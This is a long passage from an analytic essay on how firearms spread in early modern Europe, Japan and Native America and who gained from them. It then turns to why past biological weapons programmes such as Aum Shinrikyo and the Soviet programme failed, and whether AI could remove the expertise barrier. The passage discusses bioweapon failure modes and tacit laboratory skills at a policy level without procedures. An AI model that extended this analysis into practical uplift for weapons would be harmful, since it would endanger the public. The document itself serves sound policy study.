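Productivity in most of the pre-industrial economy grew by 0.1% a year or less, so nearly all of these rates are high for the time. Even so, the gains were slow relative to a buyer's lifetime. At 0.8% a year, the cost of a pistol relative to its inputs takes almost 90 years to halve, and falls by about 70% over the whole 150 years.

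Some of the estimates are weak. The comparison of English muskets with spades uses only seven musket prices, and neither figure for French muskets is statistically distinguishable from zero. Prices could also have fallen because makers lost a monopoly rather than because they improved. Charles I granted English gunmakers a monopoly in 1631, the same year he gave up on archery, but Hoffman thinks it had little effect at first, because muskets were easy to import and village blacksmiths could make matchlocks. He also expects his figures to be too low overall, since they leave out improvements in the guns themselves.

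Gunmaking productivity grew fastest at the beginning. Frankfurt bought large numbers of small, crude handguns to defend its walls, and Hoffman used the city's records to estimate that productivity grew 3% a year between 1399 and 1431, as metalworkers learned to cast the guns with less copper. At that rate, the cost halves in about 23 years. Two centuries later, the savings were smaller. *The London Gunmakers and the Ordnance Office* (1986) gives the price of a new caliver as 12s 6d to 13s 4d in the early 1590s and 11s by 1603. The price then hardly changed until the Civil War.

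### What rulers gained

Armies gained much more from firearms than the price of a gun suggests. Hoffman estimates that around 1620 only 40% of French infantrymen carried a gun, and nearly all the rest carried pikes. By 1700 every infantryman had a gun, because the bayonet had made pikemen unnecessary. Successful shots per infantryman rose tenfold, from about 0.2 a minute in 1600 to 0.67 in 1700 and 2 in 1750. These figures depend on assumed rates of loading and misfiring, so any breakdown of the increase is approximate. Hoffman attributes only about 13% of it to the more reliable flintlock. By the same logarithmic calculation, about 40% came from giving guns to the men who had carried pikes, and nearly half from faster loading with better ramrods and paper cartridges. Private gun owners could also load faster, but only armies gained from replacing pikemen.

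Hoffman explains the steady improvement by comparing European war to a tournament in which the winner takes a large prize and the losers get nothing. Kings fought for glory and territory, and the rulers of major states risked little personally if they lost, so they spent heavily on war, raised taxes and copied the most recent winner. In Japan the tournament ended when the Tokugawa family defeated all its rivals. A review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, reports that European rulers also collected much more revenue per head than rulers elsewhere and invested it in warfare. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, treat this growing power to tax as key to Europe's military advantage.

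Rebels could rarely pay for war on the scale that governments could. In 1549 the English government hired German and Italian soldiers, some of them arquebusiers, to help defeat risings in Devon, Cornwall and Norfolk. In the 1690s one contractor, Maximilien Titon, supplied the French with some 600,000 flintlocks bought from small workshops. The Dutch rebelled successfully against Spain, but they had rich towns to tax and used the money to build their own state and army.

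### When a ruler is afraid of his own archers

Rulers also had to consider whom they were arming. *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (Allen and Leeson, 2015) uses this to explain why, before the age of handguns, France and Scotland preferred the crossbow even though they kept losing to the English longbow. England relied on the longbow for more than a century, and Allen and Leeson think it was clearly the better weapon. By their account, 8,000 English soldiers faced about 15,000 Scots at Halidon Hill in 1333 and killed thousands of them while losing 14 men.

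Allen and Leeson argue that the longbow was politically risky because it was cheap, easy to make and useless without a large population that practised. A king could order his subjects to become archers, but he could not take the skill away afterwards, and a noble who wanted the throne could recruit an army from the same villages. The crossbow carried less of this danger, so a king who feared his nobles more than his neighbours might sensibly choose it, even though it was the worse weapon. On this theory, only the English crown was secure enough to choose the longbow. As evidence, they compare political stability, relative wealth and the use of each weapon across countries and over time.

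Medieval England was not very stable, which is an obvious problem for the theory. When Schneier (2016) posted the paper's abstract on his computer security blog, in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*, a reader replied with a list of English upheavals, including the peasants' revolt of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the throne and the Wars of the Roses. The theory requires only that England was more stable than France and Scotland, which it may have been. But Henry took the throne in 1399, in the middle of the longbow's best years, and he was the kind of ambitious noble who should have made an English king nervous about archers.

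Another reader offered a simpler explanation, that a country without longbowmen needs decades to produce them but can train a crossbowman in a week. France may have kept the crossbow because it could not wait that long for longbowmen, regardless of what its kings thought of their nobles.

Historians' work on French armies also raises problems for the theory. Anne Curry's *Guns and Goddams* describes how the French had overtaken the English by 1449–50, with field guns and archers of their own, the *francs archers*. Prescott's *French Noble Archers from the lists of those appearing for royal musters* (2011) cites French muster regulations as direct evidence that some nobles went to war with the bow as their main weapon. Neither was responding to Allen and Leeson, whose paper came later. The *francs archers* may even support the theory, since Charles VII created the force when he was winning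 his war and was safer at home than he had been for years. With only three kingdoms to compare, it is hard to tell whether fear of revolt or something else explains the differences between them.

The argument that rulers withhold weapons for their own safety holds up better in general than it does for the longbow. Hideyoshi disarmed the villages when he no longer needed armed villagers and had reason to fear them. Italian rulers changed their minds more than once about arming their citizens. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2021) describes how the city-states replaced citizen armies with hired foreigners between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, even though mercenaries were notorious for treachery. In the early sixteenth century, many Italian states created local militias and gave them guns. Fletcher notes that in Florence, where Machiavelli supported a militia,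 republicans who opposed tyranny made access to weapons a key demand. A government that controls the supply of a weapon can withhold it for its own safety even when the weapon is cheap and works well. It has much less control once people can make the weapon themselves, as English blacksmiths could.

### Guns outside the army

Armies did much to put guns into private hands. Fletcher (2026), in *The Firearm Revolution*, argues that handguns matter "precisely because they escaped the military sphere". Militia service made guns available to bandits and to farmers, who used them for hunting and controlling livestock. As crime rose, other people asked to carry guns for protection. Governments wanted gunmakers to stay in business in case of war, which gave them a reason not to suppress the trade. Inkstick Media's *Drilling Down Part II*, which summarises earlier research by Fletcher, adds that cities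 needed guns cheap enough for their militias and that the same workshops served private buyers.

The English inquests show who those buyers were. Before 1560, artisans made up 40% of the gun users in Gunn and Gromelski's cases. Over the whole century, yeomen, who were prosperous farmers, were the largest group, at 40% of the users whose status was recorded, while soldiers and sailors were about one in six. Most private shooting was hunting, especially of birds, but the yeoman Thomas Thornton kept a gun against felons, and the widow Agnes Sargeaunt kept one to protect her house. In England, guns spread mainly to people with some money, though labourers also used them, much less often than their better-off neighbours.

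Governments worried most about guns that people could hide. A matchlock was hard to conceal because of its burning cord, but the wheellock, which came into use in the early sixteenth century, made its own sparks and could be carried loaded under a cloak. Fletcher dates the first European restriction specifically on handguns to 1517, in Styria, now part of Austria. The Habsburg territories banned wheellocks in 1518, and the Italian city of Ferrara followed in 1522. According to *Between Menace and Utility* (Nicholson, 2010), Bohemia had forbidden hunting with firearms as early as 1500, and in 1523, after much violence, its lords, knights and townsmen agreed on a much broader handgun law.

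Within a few decades, bans on small wheellocks covered the Italian peninsula. Larger guns generally remained legal for hunting and farm work, but people could not freely carry them in cities, churches or markets. High-ranking people and their servants often had permission to go armed, as they had under older weapons laws. England required property qualifications and licences for handguns, but exempted country people and those near the coast or the Scottish border. Some Italian states briefly tried to stop production of the small wheellock, but most laws targeted users. Reason (2026) says in a review of Fletcher's book that Italian states largely failed to control the social changes guns had brought. Fletcher writes in *Introducing Firearms and the State in Sixteenth-Century Italy* that some political thinkers of the time already believed the problem needed an international solution.

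Two famous shootings gave rulers good reason to worry. In January 1570 James Hamilton of Bothwellhaugh shot the Earl of Moray, the regent of Scotland, from a window as Moray rode through Linlithgow. In July 1584 Balthasar Gérard shot William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt, inside William's house in Delft. Both men had powerful backers. Hamilton's family was fighting the regent, and Philip II of Spain had offered a reward for William's death. The gun helped Hamilton more than Gérard, since it let him kill from a distance and escape. Gérard had to get almost as close as he would have with a knife, and William's guards caught him. Assassins used knives to kill Henry III of France in 1589 and Henry IV in 1610, although pistols were common by then. William's death did not end the revolt, and his son Maurice made the Dutch army a model of drilled infantry for the rest of Europe.

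The effect of guns on ordinary murders is harder to assess. Blades, sticks and bare hands still accounted for most English killings in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and homicide rates in western Europe fell over the long period when guns became common. Courts and policing were changing too, so this does not prove that guns had no effect. People at the time disagreed. Fletcher quotes a Venetian official who believed that wider ownership of weapons had helped reduce homicides around Brescia, a centre of gunmaking, while an anonymous writer doubted, in a treatise probably from the 1570s, that guns were of any practical use for self-defence.

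### How long it took, and who came out ahead

The change took from three decades to three centuries, depending on where the count starts and ends. Japan went from its first matchlocks to massed gunfire in 32 years. Italy took about 70 years to go from stocked handguns to the battle of Cerignola. England founded its trained bands 54 years after its first recorded gun accident, and its king gave up on archery 58 years after that. Three hundred years passed between Frankfurt's purchases in 1399 and the disappearance of the French pikeman. Japan is the best guide to how fast a finished weapon can spread, because its armies received a gun that Europeans had already spent more than a century improving, and even there commanders and governments had a generation to adjust.

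Firearms gave both rulers and their subjects more force, but rulers gained more. A yeoman with a caliver or an assassin with a pistol could do things his grandfather could not. But the tenfold increase in French infantry fire came from thousands of men loading and shooting together, and only someone who could pay and drill an army could use that. Nobody has directly measured the balance of force between states and their subjects, and some rebels benefited from guns for a time. By 1700, though, a private person with a gun was probably further behind his ruler's army than a villager with a longbow had been in 1400.

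## What stayed scarce once firearms were common

By 1600 a fairly prosperous farmer in western Europe could own a gun. But he needed a supply of powder to fire it more than a few times, and getting a thousand men to fire together effectively took drill, officers and a lot of money. Governments controlled most of these resources, which is a large part of why they gained more from firearms than their subjects did.

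### Powder

Charcoal and sulphur were cheap and plentiful in Tudor England, but saltpetre, the third ingredient of gunpowder, came from the continent at great expense. According to a review of David Cressy's 2013 book *Saltpeter* in *Reviews in History*, England still imported as much as 90% of its saltpetre when Elizabeth I came to the throne in 1558. Her father had tried to start a domestic industry in 1515 by commissioning a German, Hans Wolf, to gather saltpetre wherever in England he could find it. Elizabeth's government looked for new sellers in North Africa and Russia and considered large central works, but eventually commissioned "saltpetermen", who were allowed to dig on private property, mostly in stables, dovecotes and cellars. By the end of her reign, they supplied up to half of the kingdom's annual needs.

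Neighbours hated the saltpetermen. Nicholas Stephens, a saltpeterman in Oxfordshire, was so desperate to meet his quota that he let his workers dig up churches. In 1637 another badly damaged the pigeon house of Christopher Wren, the architect's father, who got redress only because he could take his case directly to the king. The crown almost always sided with the saltpetermen, and Parliament included them in its list of grievances before the Civil War.

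It is hard to tell how much of the saltpetre shortage came from ignorance. Peter Whitehorne, borrowing from an Italian treatise, had set out procedures in English that makers followed for centuries. Yet the Bohemian Joachim Gaunz complained that most English saltpetermen worked "blindly and without knowledge", and the English never adopted a more systematic method that Germans had used since the late fourteenth century. Better technique might have helped, but the shortage ended because the East India Company began to ship large amounts of saltpetre from India, and complaints about the saltpetermen died away. Charles I had struggled in the 1630s to reach a target of 288 tons a year, while imports from India topped 1,000 tons in several years of his son's reign.

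Private shooters can hardly have felt the shortage of powder as armies did, since shooting birds took very little of it. In the English Civil War, Parliament held the powder mills in London, Portsmouth and Hull. The king's saltpetre makers met only a fraction of his needs, so he depended on imports to keep fighting. According to Reviews in History, this probably contributed to his defeat.

Victory at Plassey in 1757 gave Britain control of Bengal and about 70% of the world's saltpetre production, which left other countries short. The French blamed saltpetre shortages for their defeat in the Seven Years War, and then put their leading chemist, Antoine Lavoisier, in charge of production at home. Output rose by about half, from 832 tons in 1775 to 1,273 tons in 1784, so expertise could ease the shortage when a state paid for it. The American colonists were desperately short of saltpetre when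 they went to war with Britain in 1775. They made only a fraction of what they needed, and France supplied the powder. Armies depended on saltpetre until chemists developed new explosives in the late nineteenth century.

### Making guns and mending them

A village blacksmith could make a matchlock, so guns did not stay scarce for long in most of Europe. Getting thousands of guns that all took the same bullet was much harder. In *From the House of Orange to the House of Bush* (2003), the historian Geoffrey Parker describes how the Dutch managed it during their revolt against Spain. The arsenal at Delft issued three muskets in 1574, 1,078 in 1591 and 1,929 in 1599. That year the Dutch commanders sent five model muskets to gunmakers in Holland and told them to copy the design and calibre exactly. By contrast, English soldiers in Ireland in the early 1640s opened their barrels of bullets, found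 most of them a size too large, and had to gnaw off the extra lead while the enemy threatened to destroy them.

The number of craftsmen still limited the supply of firearms until factories took over production. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz credits mass production with turning the rifle from a craft weapon that few forces had into a widely available one.

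Many Native Americans were excellent shots but depended on other people's gunsmiths. A reviewer of Silverman's *Thundersticks* (2016), a history of firearms in Native America, points out that no Native American society could make guns or gunpowder. *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* (Holden, 2016) presents Silverman's argument that some Native nations nevertheless had better guns than the colonial forces they fought and used them better. Men learned to cast shot and do basic repairs. Another review of the book, Origins' *"Allese Rondade", that is to say, "Shoot!"*, mentions smithing tools from Native camps and a growing self-sufficiency that worried the English. But Native Americans still needed traders for powder, new guns and much of the repair work.

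Silverman argues that there were too many sellers of gunpowder for any of them to control their Native customers. Native leaders dealt with the English, French, Dutch and Spanish, with rival English colonies, and with other Native nations that acted as middlemen. They told traders to provide powder, shot and gunsmithing on acceptable terms or lose the business, which was valuable because Native hunters supplied most of the colonies' furs and skins. Colonial officials who feared an expensive war gave away munitions and repairs as diplomatic presents, so often that some powerful nations hardly paid for them.

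Colonial and American arms embargoes against Native enemies also failed in King Philip's War in the 1670s, Pontiac's War in the 1760s and the Second Seminole War in the 1830s. Some traders kept selling even at the risk of execution, and some army officers and officials joined the black market. What limited success the embargoes had usually came from recruiting other Native nations as allies, which meant giving them guns. Withholding powder gave a government little control over a nation that could buy it from the government's rivals or from smugglers on the government's own side.

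### Why a crowd with guns was not an army

Drill, unlike a gun, could not be bought from a smuggler. One purpose of drill was to make up for slow loading. If a hundred gunners who each take two minutes to reload all fire together, none of them has a loaded gun for the next two minutes, and cavalry can ride in among them. If they instead form ten ranks of ten, the front rank can fire and walk to the back to reload while the next rank steps up, which allows a volley every twelve seconds. By the time the tenth rank has fired, the first is loaded and at the front again.

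Both groups average 50 shots a minute. But the manoeuvre, which soldiers called the countermarch, keeps some of the unit's guns loaded at all times. It also gives men at the back a clear view when their turn comes, whereas in a crowd they would be shooting past their friends' heads. It works only if every man loads in the time allowed and goes the right way after firing.

Parker traces the European version to a letter that Count Willem Lodewijk of Nassau wrote in December 1594 to his cousin Maurice, who commanded the Dutch army. Willem Lodewijk had read an ancient account of soldiers who threw their javelins in turn, and he adapted the method to firearms. He drew the path of each rank in dots, warned Maurice that people might laugh, and hoped the English colonels would not find out and copy it.

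Others had already proposed much the same idea. Thomas Digges, the English writer who complained about soldiers who could not march, did so in print in 1579 and again in 1590, and the Spanish veteran Martín de Eguiluz described a version in 1586. Digges admitted that he was describing how he would like men to train, and he expected professional soldiers to deride it. The Nassau cousins had an army that had to obey them. In August 1595 they exercised some 2,000 men at once, about a third of the army, and then drilled the troops every day. Four years later recruits were still practising two or three times a week. Parker counts six years from the letter to the first real test, at the battle of Nieuwpoort in 1600.

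Nieuwpoort is weaker evidence for the power of drill than its fame suggests. No witness clearly describes a countermarch there. Parker infers one from accounts of steady fire by a large block of musketeers. Sir Francis Vere, who led the Dutch vanguard, wrote that the ground prevented his side from using its agility, though he was wounded early and missed part of the battle. The Dutch won, but Maurice then had to abandon the campaign. His opponents had some drill too, since a Spanish colonel in Flanders had been exercising his men two or three times a week in 1588.

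Other states were convinced anyway. Maurice authorised de Gheyn's drill book in 1607, and translations and cheap copies soon followed. Brandenburg asked for two Dutch drillmasters in 1610, several other German states hired their own, and a military academy at Siegen began teaching the Dutch system to young gentlemen in 1616. At the battle of Lützen in 1632, according to Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, both armies for the first time drew up their musketeers in ranks with field guns to protect them. Parker's larger claim, that changes like these amounted to a military revolution and helped Europeans conquer much of the world, has many critics. Jeremy Black, for example, places the major changes in the Middle Ages or after 1660. This dispute is about how much volley fire mattered in world history and doesn't change how hard it was to learn.

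The books did not remove that difficulty, and units still needed people who had done the drill before. De Gheyn's manual had been available in English for more than thirty years when an officer in Ireland, soon after the rebellion of 1641, ordered a countermarch at a bad moment. His raw soldiers did not know which way to turn. The enemy attacked, and the musketeers threw away their weapons and ran. Over the next ten years, veterans came home from continental armies, and English troops in Ireland used volleys much more.

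### What it cost to train a gunner

Drill was also expensive. In 1567 the English government abandoned a plan to train 4,000 arquebusiers that would have cost £16,656 a year, according to Boynton, cited in Bow vs. Musket. That comes to about £4 3s a man each year, or about 125 days' pay for an ordinary person, who then earned eight pence a day.

A new caliver cost about 13s in the early 1590s, or 19 to 20 days' pay at the same wage. If prices were similar in 1567, a year of training cost more than six times as much as the gun, and the government would have had to pay for the training again the next year. The total may have included some equipment, but even after subtracting the price of a new gun for each man, about £3 10s per man would remain.

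Most of the expense came from things the state had never had to buy for archery. The government had to pay each man for his time, pay his instructor, and provide powder for target practice and mock battles, often with cash prizes for the best shots. The crown could even make money from archery by fining men who did not practise. In 1567, officials hoped to recover some of the cost of the new training by charging the public to watch.

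England settled for its trained bands, while the Dutch spent more freely. Between 1585 and 1621, the province of Holland spent the most on weapons in 1599. A private person could save up for a gun, but a company of a hundred trained gunners at the 1567 rate would have cost over £400 a year. Almost no one except rulers, great nobles and rich towns could afford to drill troops.

### Two theories of who gains from a new weapon

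Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. By an innovation he means a way of fighting, not just a piece of equipment. His theory fits this history well, though he built it on much later weapons. It implies that the matchlock should have spread to almost anyone, because it was cheap and a man could use it alone, while infantry that fired in volleys should have spread only to states with money and obedient officers.

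Horowitz's best example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but at first thought of its planes as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a moving airfield, which transformed naval war. Carrier warfare required so much money and reorganisation that most countries never attempted it and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required little reorganisation, since even a crude one made its owner powerful. For nuclear weapons, he expects the barrier to fall over time as information spreads and more scientists gain experience.

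Money mattered least for suicide bombing, and Horowitz explains its spread by how groups were organised. He argues that old, successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never took it up because they had settled habits and many people who could block a change, while al-Qaeda was more flexible. This part of the theory has the weakest support. Horowitz measures a group's flexibility by its age, but critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF object that the management research he relies on does not justify this, and they think size would be a better measure.

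Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018 and concluded that AI could either narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak states. If militaries could easily adapt commercial AI, it would spread fast and narrow the gap. The gap would widen if the best systems needed specifically military research, or more computing power than most countries could afford. He was writing about the balance between states and said little about individuals.

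The political scientist Stephen Biddle cautions against expecting better weapons to make up for poor skills. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) examines a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War in which American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to enemy fire. Many people credited American technology, but Biddle thought it was so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes that left them exposed to it. They parked their tanks behind piles of sand that gave away their positions and gave no protection, and their forward posts failed to warn them of the attack.

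He tested the idea with a detailed computer simulation of the battle, in which researchers could correct the Iraqi mistakes, take away American equipment or make the American attack clumsier. The simulated American losses were as follows.

| What the researchers changed | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqis properly dug in, but not warned | 5 |
| Iraqis warned, but not properly dug in | about 2 |
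| Iraqis both dug in and warned | almost 50 |
| Americans without heat-sensing sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Americans advancing in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

An Iraqi force that made neither mistake would have destroyed more than 70% of the American vehicles, despite the Americans' better equipment. Fixing only one mistake made hardly any difference. Biddle concluded that modern technology acts as a "wedge" that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, because each new weapon makes errors more damaging and skilled armies make fewer of them.

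The simulation supports this only in part. Biddle describes no run in which attackers with the older equipment face a defence that makes neither mistake, so the results do not show how much the new equipment was worth against a skilled enemy. He also acknowledges that a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions. Training at the US Army's centre in the Mojave Desert provides some independent support. A highly practised opposing force there, equipped to represent the same Soviet-designed tanks the Iraqis had, almost always beat visiting American units in the newest American tanks.

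Biddle later extended the argument to the whole twentieth century. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the resulting book, says he chose three historical cases that seemed to favour rival explanations based on numbers or technology, and found that his own did better in each. It adds that one reason some states cannot catch up is that modern tactics require junior officers to make their own decisions, and an autocrat may be afraid to let them. Allen and Leeson attribute a similar fear to kings who would not arm their subjects with longbows.

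### Small groups that gained anyway

Biddle's theory in *Military Power* (2004) covers conventional war between armies and leaves out guerrilla fighting. An army that wants to take and hold ground has to do many difficult things at once, and a mistake in any of them can be fatal. People who want to ambush a column or defend a swamp can often choose a fight that requires far fewer of these skills.

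Native American nations often fought this way. Silverman argues that they made an informed choice to use muskets for close-range ambushes, attacks on fortified settlements and even hunting. Other historians have often supposed that early muskets were too slow and inaccurate to be worth more than a bow, and that Native people wanted them mainly for the noise and smoke. Nations that got guns early or in large numbers became regional powers without needing a European-style treasury or formal drill. They included the Five Nations of the Iroquois in the north-east, the Comanches on the southern Plains and the Sitka Tlingits in Alaska.

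The Seminoles of Florida were a small group that used guns against a much stronger neighbour. The Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016) recounts how, in the years after the American Revolution, they bought weapons from Cuban and British traders and used them to keep American settlers and slave catchers off their land. They also armed nearby villages of Black Seminoles, many of whom had escaped from plantations. Florida was then Spanish, which gave the Seminoles foreign suppliers and a border to shelter behind.

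These successes count against any theory in which the benefits of a new weapon always go to the richest and best-organised users. They are less of a problem for Horowitz's theory, because people who already knew how to raid needed little money or reorganisation to do it with muskets. Reliable suppliers were scarce for many Native nations, and a nation that found one could become much stronger within a few years. Most nations remained well armed until their final defeat by the United States or a colonial power, so Silverman rejects the idea that a shortage of guns explains it.

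The gains also came largely from other Native people's losses. The Westos, Creeks and Chickasaws of the south-east used their guns to capture people from other nations and sell them as slaves. People with fewer guns lost their land, horses or freedom, often to neighbours who had been no stronger until they got guns from traders.

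## Past weapons programmes: how far expertise was the obstacle

Cults and governments tried to make biological weapons long before AI chatbots existed, and most of them did badly. If they failed for lack of expertise, a tool that supplies it removes a protection the world has relied on. But AI may change less than Amodei fears if the main obstacles were something else, like the lack of money and drill that kept most gun owners from becoming an army.

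There are few cases to judge from. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two non-state efforts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, and the other was the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. The remaining evidence comes from secret state programmes, which historians know mainly through interviews with people who worked in them.

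### A cult with money and graduates

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should bring on the apocalypse, and it spent millions of dollars on weapons. Japanese investigators asked mostly about its chemical weapons, because those had killed people. The fullest account of its biological work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which is based on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research.

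The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried several times between 1990 and 1993 to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, and as far as anyone knows it made nobody ill. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral study in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. But the programme head was not a microbiologist and had no practical feel for the work. As an expert in a neighbouring field, he was somewhere between a novice and someone trained for the work.

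Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that several things went wrong and any one of them could have prevented an attack. Some had little to do with science. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. The biological work did not restart until 1992.

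Aum's chemical programme did kill people. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999). Danzig attributed the difference between the chemical and biological programmes partly to the kind of skill each needed. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while suitably trained chemists can follow written instructions, as Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports.

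### What went wrong in state programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argued in a 2012 article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, that gathering the right information and expertise is not enough to produce a weapon. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she compared Aum with the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes. Four scholars reviewed the book, and she replied, in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

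The United States worked on biological weapons for almost three decades. It could research, produce and test them, but it never made one that suited its armed forces. The programme had low priority, managers reorganised it repeatedly, and nobody was responsible for keeping politicians and scientists in touch. The Soviet Union spent far more and made large quantities of several agents. By the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the Americans, despite starting 20 years earlier. Another two decades of heavy spending did not produce the genetically engineered weapons its leaders wanted.

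The causes of failure in the five programmes fall into six broad classes.

| Obstacle | Aum Shinrikyo | State programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The chief biologist had trained in a neighbouring field | Iraq replaced scientists with party loyalists |
| Practice | Staff had little hands-on experience | American and Soviet teams lost know-how when work moved to new sites |
| Organisation | The leader's whims set the direction | Rivalry and political interference; some Soviet staff faked results |
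| Secrecy | Fear of the police interrupted the work | Hiding from inspectors and rivals raised costs and kept scientists apart |
| Materials | Fear of being traced limited where it could get supplies | Soviet facilities suffered shortages and power cuts |
| Delivery | Equipment was crude | American weapons did not suit the military; Iraq never had a working one |

Secrecy became a bigger problem for weapons programmes after 1972, when most governments agreed to ban these weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has no inspectors, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it did a lot of good by forcing programmes to hide their work, which made it hard for scientists to learn from one another.

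### Two readings of the same record

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous technology, argues that expertise was the bottleneck for Aum. In its account, the cult had plenty of resources but understood its weapons poorly, and a capable AI could supply the missing knowledge.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reads the same history differently. She thinks even experts fail when working conditions are bad. Soviet scientists had decades of relevant research behind them and still struggled, because managers split up their teams, and the Communist Party and the KGB interfered. South Africa's scientists had no such interference, but their director, Wouter Basson, used his freedom to enrich himself at the programme's expense. If she is right, most of the obstacles would remain even with an AI that answers technical questions.

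Organisational problems alone don't easily explain why Aum's chemical programme killed people, in the sarin attack, and its biological programme did not. The same leader ran both, with the same secrecy and erratic management. Part of the difference must come from the two fields or the skills of the people assigned to them. The biological work may simply have been harder, but that would also make expertise more important.

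The two readings are also hard to separate, because bad organisation can destroy knowledge. Iraq started with a reasonably strong scientific base, then lost it when the regime insisted on loyalists, which could count as a failure of either expertise or organisation. An AI adviser might have replaced some of what the purged scientists knew, but it could not have made frightened officials report bad news to Saddam Hussein.

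Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, points out that the Soviet programme's failure with genetic engineering is a poor test of what the technique can do. The programme had so many problems that he wonders how it produced anything useful at all. Aum was also badly run, so its failure is weak evidence of how a well-run group would do. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task.

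Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, objects that the book never clearly defines success. An army wants a weapon it can aim and store without endangering its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill a lot of people can do without much of that. Hymans cites the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he says might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the release was an accident with an agent still under development, and that she counts a weapon as working if it can cause mass casualties when someone uses it. By that standard the Americans and Soviets succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not. Her reply clarifies the definition, but Hymans is still right that military dissatisfaction is a poor measure of how much harm a programme could have done.

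### How long the missing skill takes to learn

Most of the debate over AI and biology is now about tacit knowledge. Researchers on both sides divide it into roughly Sandbrink's three kinds: weak (unwritten, but possible to write down), somatic (physical skill) and communal (spread across a team).

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think these categories matter less than how long each skill takes to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October post from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they and their co-authors drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate the following times.

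| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, though they argue that some expert judgement is unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything in the table, which makes skills that take a few weeks' practice sound as hard to learn as those that take a career. As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering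 biology, each year.

The student numbers show that a great many people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone in a few weeks, since most of those students had teachers, classmates and a working laboratory. The time estimates also come from experienced scientists, who may not remember well what it was like to be a beginner.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, arguing that written instructions are always incomplete and must be adapted to the place where people use them. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that one institute designed and a facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. The staff there had detailed instructions and samples, but production took five years. They could not fill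 the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. The final product differed from the original.

She doubts that AI changes this very much, because a novice cannot tell good advice from bad, and even perfect instructions do not give anyone manual skill. She also thinks people define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as a list of tips that a chatbot could supply. Some personal skill is unconscious, so an expert could not describe it, and a team's shared knowledge tends to be lost when the team breaks up.

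The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers adapting instructions to local conditions unavoidable, and the SecureBio table lists it as a skill that takes months to years. They disagree mostly about whether a person would need that skill to do serious harm. Stepnogorsk cannot settle this, because the staff there were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale to a military standard. A lone actor would have a smaller aim but no team of designers to help.

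New technology has weakened some of these barriers before. Revill and Jefferson, who study the treaty banning biological weapons, concluded that information and communications technology had partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge. An AI that can answer follow-up questions ought to erode it further, at least for weak tacit knowledge. But forecasts of a sudden collapse in the need for skill have a poor record. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes one writer who said in 2003 that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and another who in 2008 imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. Neither was thinking of a tool that could discuss users' mistakes with them, so their failure is only a mild reason to doubt forecasts about AI. Laboratory trials with novices are a better guide than the record of either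 earlier technology or earlier forecasts.

### Does training also filter intentions?

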